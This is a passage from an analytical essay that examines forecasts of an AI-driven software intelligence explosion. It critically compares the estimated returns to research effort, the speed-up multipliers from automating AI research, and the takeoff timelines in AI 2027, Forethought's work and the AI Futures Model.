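Researchers, compute and software grew together, which makes it hard to tell how much progress would have happened on fixed hardware. More compute allows more experiments, but the size of that effect is disputed. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model, using data from four AI companies. Compute can also make an existing algorithm more valuable without any new research.

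*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides direct evidence of this second effect. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, across a range of training compute. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute typical of 2017.

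The increase from 7.9 to 29 is almost two doublings of measured efficiency, and it came entirely from using the same invention at a larger scale. An analysis that credits those doublings to researchers will overstate what they could have achieved without more chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the Epoch study that estimated the eight-month doubling time, attributed a sevenfold gain to the transformer, about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over nine years when measured in doublings. The paper notes that this estimate could be too low if part of the transformer's value came from making good use of more compute.

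The gains from some improvements did not depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Adam, a widely used training algorithm, over simpler gradient descent changed little as compute grew, as did the advantage of a modern transformer over an early one. Research on fixed hardware could still find gains of this kind. If hardware stops growing when the scale is already large, an algorithm that works best at large scale keeps its advantage, but the advantage no longer increases.

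Forethought's factor of 9/16 is meant to deal with this problem, but a factor slightly under one half would bring the final r below 1, with the other adjustments unchanged. One can't simply subtract from r the large share of gains that Gundlach and colleagues trace to scale-dependent innovations, because those innovations also help at a fixed scale. But the size of that share suggests that a correction taken from image recognition may be too small for language models.

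### A parallel-labour exponent above 1

The separate estimates of λ and β are less reliable than the estimates of their ratio. Taken literally, Ho and Whitfill's average λ of 1.40 means that researchers make more progress by all working at once than by spreading the same work over a longer time. If past discoveries had no effect on the difficulty of new ones, a hundred researchers working for one year would achieve 32% more than fifty working for two.

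A modest effect like this is conceivable in a small field, where each new person brings skills that others lack, but it is hard to believe for very large numbers of researchers. With a λ of 1.40, Aschenbrenner's millionfold increase in research effort would make progress about 250 million times faster, whereas he assumed a tenfold speed-up. Ho and Whitfill call estimates above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate the individual exponents well.

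The US productivity data have the same weakness. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so the data fit strong duplication of effort about as well as strong benefits from working in parallel. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each AI subfield, so they had to start from broad prior assumptions about the exponents. These assumptions probably account for much of the 1.40 estimate.

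An estimate of r can be right even if λ is unreliable, because r is a ratio and stays the same when both exponents are too high by the same proportion. But an unreliable λ undermines calculations of how quickly progress would accelerate, including the example from Chan and colleagues, which uses Ho and Whitfill's averages for both exponents. Economists also developed and tested the underlying equation on economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, so even a good estimate of λ from those conditions might not hold when the number of researchers rises by orders of magnitude.

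### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on the existing data would add little, and they propose experiments instead. In one, researchers would train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and datasets to measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If most progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill might consider an explosion less likely, though they point out that AI systems can also filter data, generate problems and build training environments.

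A second experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. This would address the largest disagreement between the estimates, how far r falls when compute stops growing. Random assignment matters because the best-funded laboratories also tend to have strong researchers, so simply comparing laboratories can't separate the effect of compute from that of talent.

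They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they compared transformers and LSTMs, though far below frontier scale, and their results suggest that the answer varies by algorithm. In their 2026 assessment, Chan and colleagues cite no experiment with randomised compute budgets and still describe the data on compute as limited.

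A decisive version of the scaling test would require training runs as large as those of the leading AI companies, which few other organisations can afford. The randomised test would be cheaper because it could start with small budgets, but its results would apply to frontier research only if compute has a similar effect at both scales.

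## How much faster research goes when AI does the work

The returns to research effort determine whether progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over the research. The initial speed of progress depends on how much the takeover speeds up research. No historical data exist on this speedup, because no company has ever multiplied its research staff by several hundred overnight. Forecasters have instead asked researchers how large they expect it to be, guessed the gain from each change in how research is done, or put the extra labour into the growth equation.

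### Two measures of the speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, use a "progress multiplier". This is the number of weeks a leading AI company would need, without research help from any AI built after 2024, to match the software progress it makes in one week with its current AI. In both cases, the company's training compute does not increase significantly.

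Forethought estimates the "initial speed-up" from ASARA (AI that fully automates AI research). This is the pace of software progress just after a company deploys ASARA, divided by the actual pace from 2020 to 2024.

The estimates use different baselines. A progress multiplier compares the pace of research using AI with the pace people could achieve without it at the same time. By then, the easy improvements may be gone and human research may be slower than in the early 2020s, so a multiplier of 25 could mean less than 25 times the recent pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland also raise the multiplier as AI improves, whereas Forethought estimates a single jump and uses the feedback equation to model any later change in pace.

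The estimates also differ in what the AI workers can do. All of them are for 30 AI workers per human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as a human.

| Workforce | Ability | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Matches the company's best engineers at coding, while people choose the experiments | 5 |
| ASARA (Forethought) | Matches the people it replaces at all research tasks | 8 |
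| Superhuman AI researcher (*AI 2027*) | Matches the best researchers at all research tasks | 25 |

### Automating only the coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. They estimate that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast. But researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

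Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* found that engineering work such as coding and debugging takes more of researchers' time than planning does. But if saving time were the only benefit, coding would have to take up about 81% of the research cycle for a 100-fold speedup in coding to make the whole cycle five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead get a fivefold speedup by guessing a range for each way that nearly unlimited programming labour would help a company get more out of the same chips.

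| Effect | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Loss of diversity | 0.8 to 1 times |

Flexible prioritisation means temporarily giving most of the chips to the most important project. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if a team that normally has a fifth of the company's compute were given all of it, the team would work only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team might work nearly five times as fast.

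AI coders could also redesign experiments to need less compute. They could look for bugs before each run and stop the run once the outcome was clear, whereas medium-sized experiments now often run overnight with nobody watching. More complex experiments would test several variables at once. But copies of one model share the same blind spots, and this loss of diversity slows research.

Multiplying the ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. The interval is fairly narrow because a high value for one factor tends to offset a low value for another. If the guesses were all too high or all too low for the same reason, they wouldn't offset each other, and the result could run from 1.9, the product of the low ends, to 18, the product of the high ends.

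Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5, which they call a guess. They point out that the coders would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which the calculation leaves out. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced their original model, forecasts fully automated coding three to five years later than the original did, largely because they now expect smaller speed-ups before AI automates all of the research.

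### Automating the choice of experiments

Superhuman coders may lack "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Taste is especially valuable when compute is scarce, because experiments that are twice as informative yield twice the progress from the same chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use this point to answer an objection based on Amdahl's law: if a tenth of the research process can't be sped up, the whole process can't become more than ten times as fast. They reply that this limits how quickly a company can repeat the process, but not how much it learns each time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat taste as a separate skill. It acknowledges that progress after full automation could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste made research orders of magnitude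 more efficient.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher in three ways. In one, they multiplied the coder's 5 by further factors, including 2 to 8 for the better taste from having many researchers think about each decision and 1.5 to 5 for each researcher's better taste. The result was 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. They set this estimate aside because it felt too high, although they did not identify a wrong factor. This casts doubt on the coder's multiplier too, since it comes from the same method and they had no survey to check it against.

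They also chained together answers to several survey questions. If the human staff worked 30 times as fast with the same chips, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a researcher with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of the normal pace, and extended this to a thirtieth with a power law:

30 × 0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

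They put the second term at 0.22, which makes research about 7 times as fast. The correct value is 0.26, which makes it nearly 8 times as fast. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researchers, and by roughly a half for the loss of diversity. They concluded that research would go 26 times as fast, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. Correcting the arithmetic would raise the 26 to about 29.

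For the third estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland used interviews in which five researchers said how much faster AI progress would be if 30 copies of each employee worked 30 times as fast. The answers averaged 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of AI progress comes from growing compute, which automation would not speed up, so software progress would have to speed up about twice as much as overall progress. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for the quality of the best researchers and got 24, with a 90% interval from 5 to 112.

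Because the last two methods gave similar answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a multiplier of 25, then scaled that up to 250 and 2,000 for later superintelligent systems. But the two methods started from different estimates for the same scenario, in which 30 copies of each employee work 30 times as fast. The chained questions give 7 × 3 = 21, while the interviews give 10. Both methods then multiply by 2.5, but only the chained questions include a reduction for the loss of diversity. Reducing both would have given about 26 and 12.

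### What the surveys can show

The assumption that research would run at 40% of its current pace with a tenth of the compute comes from an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. Their answers ranged from 20% of the current pace to no slowdown, with a median of 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought research at frontier companies depends more on compute. With 60%, the first step of the chain would give a 14-fold speed-up instead of a 7-fold one, and with the lowest answer it would give less than a 3-fold one.

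They also asked in a Twitter poll, which received 185 votes, how much faster research would go with ten times more compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. This is evidence that extra compute alone would not help most respondents very much, but it does not show how much their research would slow if compute were cut.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based the factor of 2.5 for better researchers on the answers of eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the friend's company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25. They took the square root because they assumed that a real company, which already has some of its best people, is about halfway between those two cases.

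Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the five interviews, held in March 2024. The interviewers found the researchers through their own professional networks and considered them most representative of people who expect fairly fast progress. Four expected the next three to five years of progress to come 1.5, 3, 3.3 and 10 times as fast. The fifth expected 60 years of progress in three years, a 20-fold speed-up. The geometric mean of the five speed-ups is 5.

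Some answers depended heavily on how much progress the researcher was asked about. The researcher who expected a tenfold speed-up for the next three years of progress thought ten years of progress would still take three or four years. Another expected a threefold speed-up for three years of progress and a larger one, five- to tenfold, for ten.

The scenario also assumed more compute than would be available in a software explosion. The interviewees were told that compute would keep growing at its usual rate, and that the company would have additional compute to run the AI workers. Most of them still named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main constraint. That constraint would be tighter with a fixed stock of chips, so their estimates are probably too high for a software explosion.

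These samples are too small and selective to give a reliable average, but they show that people who have worked at leading companies can disagree by more than a factor of ten. None of the five expected close to a 900-fold speed-up from 900 times as much labour. More respondents would reduce the noise, but they would still be guessing about a kind of company none of them had seen.

### Why multiplying separate gains can mislead

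The interviewers also asked about separate gains, such as having no bugs, designing better experiments, running smaller ones and allocating resources better. Multiplying each researcher's gains together gave a geometric mean speed-up of 14 across the researchers, compared with 5 when the researchers estimated the overall speed-up directly.

Much of this gap seems to come from one person. The researcher who expected a 20-fold speed-up overall gave individual gains that multiply to between 400 and 20,000. Two others put numbers on all four gains. Theirs multiply to only about 1.9 and 1.5, compared with direct answers of 1.5 and 3 respectively for three years of progress, so only one of the two gave a higher estimate when considering the gains separately.

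The products are still doubtful for two reasons. Most of the interviewees' figures applied only to the experimental part of a project. The gains also overlap, because catching bugs, stopping failed runs early and using smaller experiments partly save the same compute. For example, stopping an experiment early saves less if the experiment is already small. The calculation that gave 417 has the same overlap problem, and it includes more factors that can overlap.

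Researchers in the interviews also gave reasons to doubt some of the factors behind the coder's multiplier. One researcher thought there was little to gain from better allocation because companies already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments. Another pointed out that small experiments can miss techniques that work only at scale. Training on human feedback, for example, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

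### Forethought's range

Forethought considered several estimates of the initial speed-up. From the interviews, it got 10 by doubling the direct answers and 28 by doubling the product of the separate gains. From *AI 2027*, it took 5 for the coder, 417 for the superhuman researcher, and 21 from the survey chain before any change in the workers' quality. Some of these estimates aren't independent, because the 10 and the 28 come from the same five people, and Kokotajlo and Lifland built the 417 on the 5.

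Forethought also calculated the speed-up from its own growth model, using a labour share (α) of 0.5 and a parallel-labour exponent (λ) of 0.6:

- 30 times as many researchers: 30^(λα) = 30^0.3 = 2.8
- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^α = 30^0.5 = 5.5
- both together: 2.8 × 5.5 = 15

Making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers, because a person who thinks faster doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. If the two helped equally, the speedup would be 900^0.3, or about 7.7. The result is also sensitive to labour's share, and the speedup falls from 15 to about 6 with the one-third share that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. The model assumes that labour can always partly replace compute. That assumption is disputed, and it is especially doubtful here because labour rises 900-fold while compute doesn't rise at all.

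In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with a fifth of a normal AI company's staff, none of them better than the current median, and only a week to use the compute that the normal company uses in a year. They think the normal company could match that week's progress in a tenth of a year or less. If cutting labour reduces progress that much, they argue, adding labour should increase it about as much. They conclude that a company with 50 times the normal staff, all world-class and working 50 times as fast, would make progress at least ten times as fast as the normal company, and their best guess is 20 times.

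The argument depends on gains and losses being roughly symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for some asymmetry by comparing a fivefold cut in staff with a 50-fold increase. They also consider an analogy with a wheat crop, which is ruined by a hundredth of its usual water but hardly improved by a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research works this way, because progress has continued while the compute available for research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012. That reply is weaker if useful experiments have grown along with the compute supply, as Forethought assumes the most important ones have.

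Most of Forethought's estimates are above 8, but it chose 8 as its median, with probability spread evenly on a log scale from 2 to 32. It went lower because less capable AI will probably speed up research before full automation and find many of the easy improvements first. Forethought doesn't calculate the size of this effect, but its difficulty exponent of 0.25 implies that lowering the speed-up from 15 to 8 would require earlier AI to have added about 3.6 doublings of software beyond what people would have achieved by then. At the pace Forethought assumes for recent years, that is about 11 months of progress, which doesn't seem excessive.

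Forethought's median is still more optimistic than Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up, because Aschenbrenner assumed a millionfold increase in research effort rather than a 900-fold one. His figures imply an exponent of one sixth, so 900 times the effort would make progress only about three times as fast.

### How far the first jump goes towards the threshold

If the first jump were instant and the new pace lasted a year, training efficiency would rise by the following numbers of orders of magnitude, depending on how fast it had been doubling.

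| Speed-up | Doubling every 9 months | Every 6 months | Every 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (superhuman coder) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 (Forethought's median) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 15 (Forethought's growth model) | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 25 (superhuman AI researcher) | 10.0 | 15.1 | 20.1 |

If efficiency has been doubling every six months, the figure Forethought uses, its median speed-up would raise efficiency by 4.8 orders of magnitude in a year, just short of the threshold of 5. Forethought's range for the speed-up implies a 49% chance of reaching the threshold if the pace stays steady. The chance is 59% if efficiency has been doubling every 4.5 months, and 34% if it has been doubling every nine.

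The coder's multiplier of 5 is too low at all three rates, and would be enough only if training efficiency were already doubling about every 3.6 months. The superhuman researcher's multiplier of 25 is enough at all three, and would still be enough if human research on fixed hardware had slowed to half its recent pace. But the lower ends of the intervals around that estimate, 8 and 5, would not be enough at the slower rates. In *AI 2027*'s estimates, reaching the threshold without further acceleration depends on AI becoming as good as the best people at choosing experiments.

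A steady pace is an assumption. With Forethought's median r, progress would accelerate slightly at first, but a company that has just gained 900 times as much labour may not be able to run experiments fast enough to use it.

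## AI 2027's takeoff forecast and the model that replaced it

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the multipliers of 5 and 25 as the first two points on a rising curve of research speed, and simulated how long AI would take to get from automating coding to superintelligence on fixed hardware. Their median, published in April 2025, was about one year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this simulation with a new model, in which choosing better experiments usually isn't enough alone to keep progress accelerating.

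### Four milestones

Forethought's model follows a single number for the level of software. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead forecast when four kinds of AI would arrive.

The first two are the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. For each, a company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies as it has human staff, each working 30 times as fast. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. This distance is measured in ratios, so if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals in every kind of cognitive work.

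They estimated how many years people would need to get from each milestone to the next without the new AI's help, extra staff or extra chips. They then divided those years by the progress multiplier, which grows as AI improves.

| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
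| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | | 2,000 |

The first date comes from the *AI 2027* scenario, and the others depend on it.

### From human years to months

The multiplier rises smoothly across each gap, by the same percentage for each equal step of progress. If people alone would need H years, and the multiplier is M₁ at the start of the gap and M₂ at the end, the calendar time is

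H × (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

Between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, H is 19 and the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The calendar time is 19 × 0.036 / 2.30 = 0.30 years, or about three and a half months, which matches the simulation's median. The formula also reproduces the simulation's 0.16 years for the last gap. For the first gap, the formula gives 0.40 years. The simulation's figure is lower, at 0.3 years, because in 15% of cases the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

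The simulated medians for the three gaps add up to about nine months, but the median for all three combined is 13 months. Each gap has a small chance of taking extremely long, so at least one long delay is more likely across all three than in any single gap.

### How five years became nineteen

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might still lack. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training environments, which people could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the missing skills would take much more compute to train, so people would first have to make training more efficient, and a 30% chance that the gap would be a scientific problem, such as learning from limited data. They guessed that solving either problem would take people about five years. They gave a 15% chance that there would be no gap.

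For the second gap they used a rule of diminishing returns: each doubling of all the effort ever spent on AI algorithms multiplies the value of an AI researcher's work by the same factor. They estimated that by the time AI matched the company's median researcher, people would have put in about ten years of work at the 2025 rate. They guessed that another five years would bring AI to the level of the best researcher. Cumulative effort would then have grown 1.5-fold, from 10 years to 15. The next milestone is twice as far away, so effort has to grow 1.5-fold two more times:

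15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75

If the step from median to best took ten years instead of five, the same rule would give 20 × 2² − 20 = 60.

The uncertainty in the second gap comes almost entirely from the five-year guess, which has an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. Putting 1 and 25 years into the formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, close to the interval in the table. The range widens this much because the formula cubes the total effort up to the superhuman researcher.

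The last gap uses the same rule, with a distance of 1.5 times the previous gap and an interval from 0.3 to 7.5 times. This produces an upper end of a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was probably too high, though they found it conceivable that progress could slow that much without more chips.

### The multipliers of 250 and 2,000

The survey of eight friends that produced the factor of 2.5 also included a question about research taste. The median answer was that a company whose staff all had the best person's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had the median person's. For AI beyond the human range, Kokotajlo and Lifland used this figure instead of the 6.25 for all skills, because they expected taste to be the main constraint once engineering took almost no effort. Two such steps multiply the speed by 3.25², or about 10, which raises it from 25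 to 250.

They put the distance to superintelligence at 1.25 times the previous one. That would multiply the speed by 10^1.25, or about 18, for a multiplier of roughly 4,400. They cut the factor from 18 to 8 to allow for worsening returns, which lowers the multiplier to 2,000. They called this a rough estimate and gave no calculation for the size of the cut.

Both figures require AI to become much better than the best humans at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than people do. They saw no sign that research taste levels off among the best humans, and argued that the best person alive is unlikely to be at the maximum. In their view, a much larger human population would probably contain someone better, and people are only a small part of the space of possible minds. They called this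 reasoning highly speculative. In reply to the objection that the multiplier might stop rising below 1,000, they said they had put little effort into estimating the plateau because a plateau at 1,000 would hardly change their scenario.

The argument makes it likely that some room exists, but it doesn't establish whether the ceiling is 10 or 1,000. Its only numbers come from eight people's impressions of their colleagues.

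### What the forecast implies about returns

Kokotajlo and Lifland inferred r from their guesses. In the step from the median to the best researcher, cumulative effort grows from 10 to 15, or about 0.58 doublings, and they assumed research speed rises about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If the step took ten years, effort would double once and r would be 2.3. Their r is based on doublings in the value of research labour, much like Forethought's, which has a median of 1.2.

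They explained the difference by how each side measures progress. Most estimates of r use efficiency, the fall in the compute needed to match an older system. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead wanted to measure how much compute the older methods would need to match the newer system. Sometimes no amount would be enough. For example, they said Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. They therefore thought that doubling r, as Forethought did to account for capability gains, was too small an adjustment. The chess example shows that the two measures can differ enormously, but it doesn't show how much they differ for AI research.

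The simulation itself uses returns (r) below 4. In the second gap, cumulative effort grows 2.25-fold while the multiplier grows tenfold, so r is about 2.8. In the third, effort grows from 34 to 129 years while the multiplier grows eightfold, so r is about 1.6. The AI Futures Project later gave the two values as 2.77 and 1.56.

With such returns, the loop accelerates strongly. Each doubling of the multiplier takes 2^(1/r) times as much additional effort as the one before, but the effort arrives twice as fast, so the time for a doubling changes by a factor of

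b = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes 64% as long as the last if r is 2.77, and 78% as long if r is 1.56.

### Objections to the first model

In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland named the human-only years as the method's biggest weakness. People inside AI companies have some sense of how much better the best researchers are, but it is hard to know how to ask anyone how long unaided humans would take to build a superintelligent researcher. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. They maintained that judgement is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

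Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch predicted a slower takeoff. They put the first gap at 0.55 years instead of 0.3. For the second gap, three of them expected people alone to need 11.5 years, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but still expected it to take a full calendar year with AI's help. Their medians imply an average speed-up of roughly 12 during that gap, compared with about 60 in the simulation, so the disagreement was mainly about the multipliers.

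The simulation holds those multipliers constant, which Kokotajlo and Lifland listed as a limitation, so even the very wide intervals in the table leave out an important source of uncertainty. If the superhuman researcher's multiplier were 8, the lower end of one of their intervals, and the later multipliers were proportionally lower, the three gaps would take about two years instead of ten months at median human-only times.

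The result also depends on the assumption that the multiplier rises smoothly. The three gaps would take 1.9 years if the multiplier stayed constant until AI reached the next milestone, and less than eight months if it rose in a straight line instead of by equal percentages. The AI Futures Project later found a problem with a similar interpolation in the *AI 2027* timelines model, which covers the years before the superhuman coder. The problem came partly from a bug and partly from an optimistic assumption about how much AI would help before it had fully automated coding.

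The timelines model also wrongly treated a twofold speed-up as permanently doubling the pace of software progress, without allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. The takeoff forecast avoids this fault because its estimates of how many years humans alone would need already include the growing difficulty, as Lifland explained to AXRP.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised a more basic objection. As Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised it, r is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiments and data, and if it starts above 1, it will fall below 1 after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had higher estimates of r and expected it to stay well above 1, but that reply depends on the same guesses as their estimates. Their next model gave a median much closer to Erdil and Barnett's view.

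The fixed-hardware assumption also produces some of the extreme upper tail, because it excludes new chips that could restart a loop stalled for lack of compute.

### The AI Futures Model

The new model uses one set of equations for the whole period from today's AI to superintelligence, which its developers divide into three stages. In the first stage, AI automates coding, until an "automated coder" could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research and improves until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The first two milestones are easier to reach than the old ones because the AI only has to match human staff, whereas the old ones also required it to be 30 times as numerous and 30 times as fast.

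The discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, includes a reader's summary of the equations. The central one is Jones's law of motion:

dS/dt = a × T × X × S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, and research effort is the product of research taste, T, and experiment throughput, X. Throughput depends on compute for experiments, C, and coding labour, L:

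X = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight of compute is w, and ρ has a median of −0.155. Because ρ is negative, coding labour can't fully make up for missing compute, so for a given amount of compute X has a ceiling however much labour the company has. Both inputs also have diminishing returns of their own, because C is physical compute raised to the power 0.65 and L is coding labour raised to the power of about 0.5.

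Lifland told AXRP that, in the model, unlimited coding labour would make research roughly 15 times as fast. The 90% interval for that ceiling runs from 2 to about 200, so it is one of the model's least certain numbers. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it has no such ceiling until AI nears the limits of intelligence. Lifland therefore expects any very fast explosion to come mostly from taste.

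The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations on this human scale each time its effective compute grows tenfold, and each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor. Taste is therefore a power of effective compute, E:

T = constant × E^m, where E = training compute × S

AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, and the company's research taste is the average over everyone who remains. That average rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and much faster once AI outperforms every researcher.

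The developers estimated m by combining surveys on how much the best researchers' taste exceeds the median researcher's with data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range at other skills. They chose β by starting the simulation in the 2010s and fitting it to the progress that followed.

### When better taste is enough

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that neither compute nor coding improves any further. X is then constant, and the growth rate of software is

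g = constant × S^(m−β)

This is the same condition as in the earlier models, with m in place of λα. If m is larger than β, better taste alone keeps progress accelerating, which the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity".

With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the ratio m/β, which corresponds to r, is 0.79. Each doubling of taste therefore takes 2^(β/m − 1), or 1.2, times as long as the one before. In the old model, each doubling of the multiplier took 0.64 to 0.78 times as long as the one before. The settings are uncertain enough that successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model.

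The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. In the old model, cumulative research effort had to grow 1.5-fold for AI to advance from the level of the median researcher to that of the best. At the new median settings, this step is a 3.7-fold improvement in taste, which requires about 2.3 orders of magnitude more software efficiency and about a 5.3-fold increase in cumulative effort.

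The new estimate is better founded because it draws on measured progress, while the old one was a guess at a number of years. But the measurements come from skills other than research taste. AI may improve more slowly at choosing experiments, where feedback is scarce, than at tasks with clear scores. It could also improve faster if companies trained it specifically to choose experiments.

Ideas get harder to find more slowly in the AI Futures Model, which has a difficulty exponent of 0.315, than in Forethought's model, where the median is 0.50 (0.25 before conversion to units of training efficiency). But each doubling of efficiency also adds much less to research effort in the AI Futures Model than in Forethought's, where the median exponent is 0.60 (0.30 before conversion). The comparison is imperfect because m covers only taste, while Forethought's 0.60 covers all gains from AI labour.

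### How long takeoff takes in the new model

The model's results with Lifland's settings differ from his own forecast, because he adjusted them for factors that the model leaves out.

| From automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than three years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | about 5 years | 2 years |

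Kokotajlo's own median is 1.5 years. He and Lifland both forecast a shorter takeoff than the model does. Lifland's main reasons were that AI would also speed up hardware design and production, and that a company with vast amounts of labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

Only the second reason applies to a software explosion. The model also lets the company's compute grow, unlike the *AI 2027* simulation, so many runs without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence within a few years. On fixed hardware, those runs would take longer or might never get there. So a two-year median is compatible with thinking that software alone probably wouldn't be enough.

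Because compute grows, the new model gives lower probabilities than the old simulation to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. From the old starting point, the superhuman coder, it still gives a 38% chance of reaching superintelligence as quickly as the old median.

Takeoff tends to be faster in runs where it starts earlier, partly because the developers assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research taste. Among simulations that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the *AI 2027* model did at its median settings. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster. If automation comes late, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

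The starting date depends in turn on how the developers extrapolate METR's time horizons, the length of coding task that AI can complete. METR objects that a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. A LessWrong reader found that raising the parameter from 0.90 to 1.00 also lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers got a takeoff of almost the same length by delaying the automated coder in other ways, and concluded that the later start lengthened takeoff, probably because compute grows more slowly by then.

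The 2026 revisions have changed the takeoff forecast only slightly. On 8 January the AI Futures Project corrected an error in its comparison with the old model, which made the new takeoff a bit slower. In the AXRP interview, published in August, Lifland still gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with a 20% chance of more than about ten. His median dates for the two milestones are 2032 and 2036. This four-year gap is longer than his median duration because, as in the old simulation, the distributions have long upper tails.

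### Doubts about research taste

The model treats taste as a general ability that improves along with AI's other capabilities. A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that taste is closer to accumulated experience. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by seeing the results of earlier ones, and that knowledge becomes outdated as research moves into new areas. Textbooks and interviews with experts could give AI a good start but wouldn't keep its taste up to date. If this is right, AI needs a steady supply of experiments to improve its taste, so a shortage of compute would slow the improvement in taste that is supposed to overcome the shortage. The objection would be weaker if AI learned more from each experiment.

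Another reader questioned the extrapolation beyond human ability. In the model, AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 50 times that person's taste, though nobody knows whether such a large difference is possible. One of the developers replied that the model includes limits that slow the growth, and cited a survey of 12 people. In their answers, each standard deviation multiplied taste by about the same factor near the top of the human range as across the whole upper half. This supports the curve within the human range, but the forecast depends more on the curve beyond that range.

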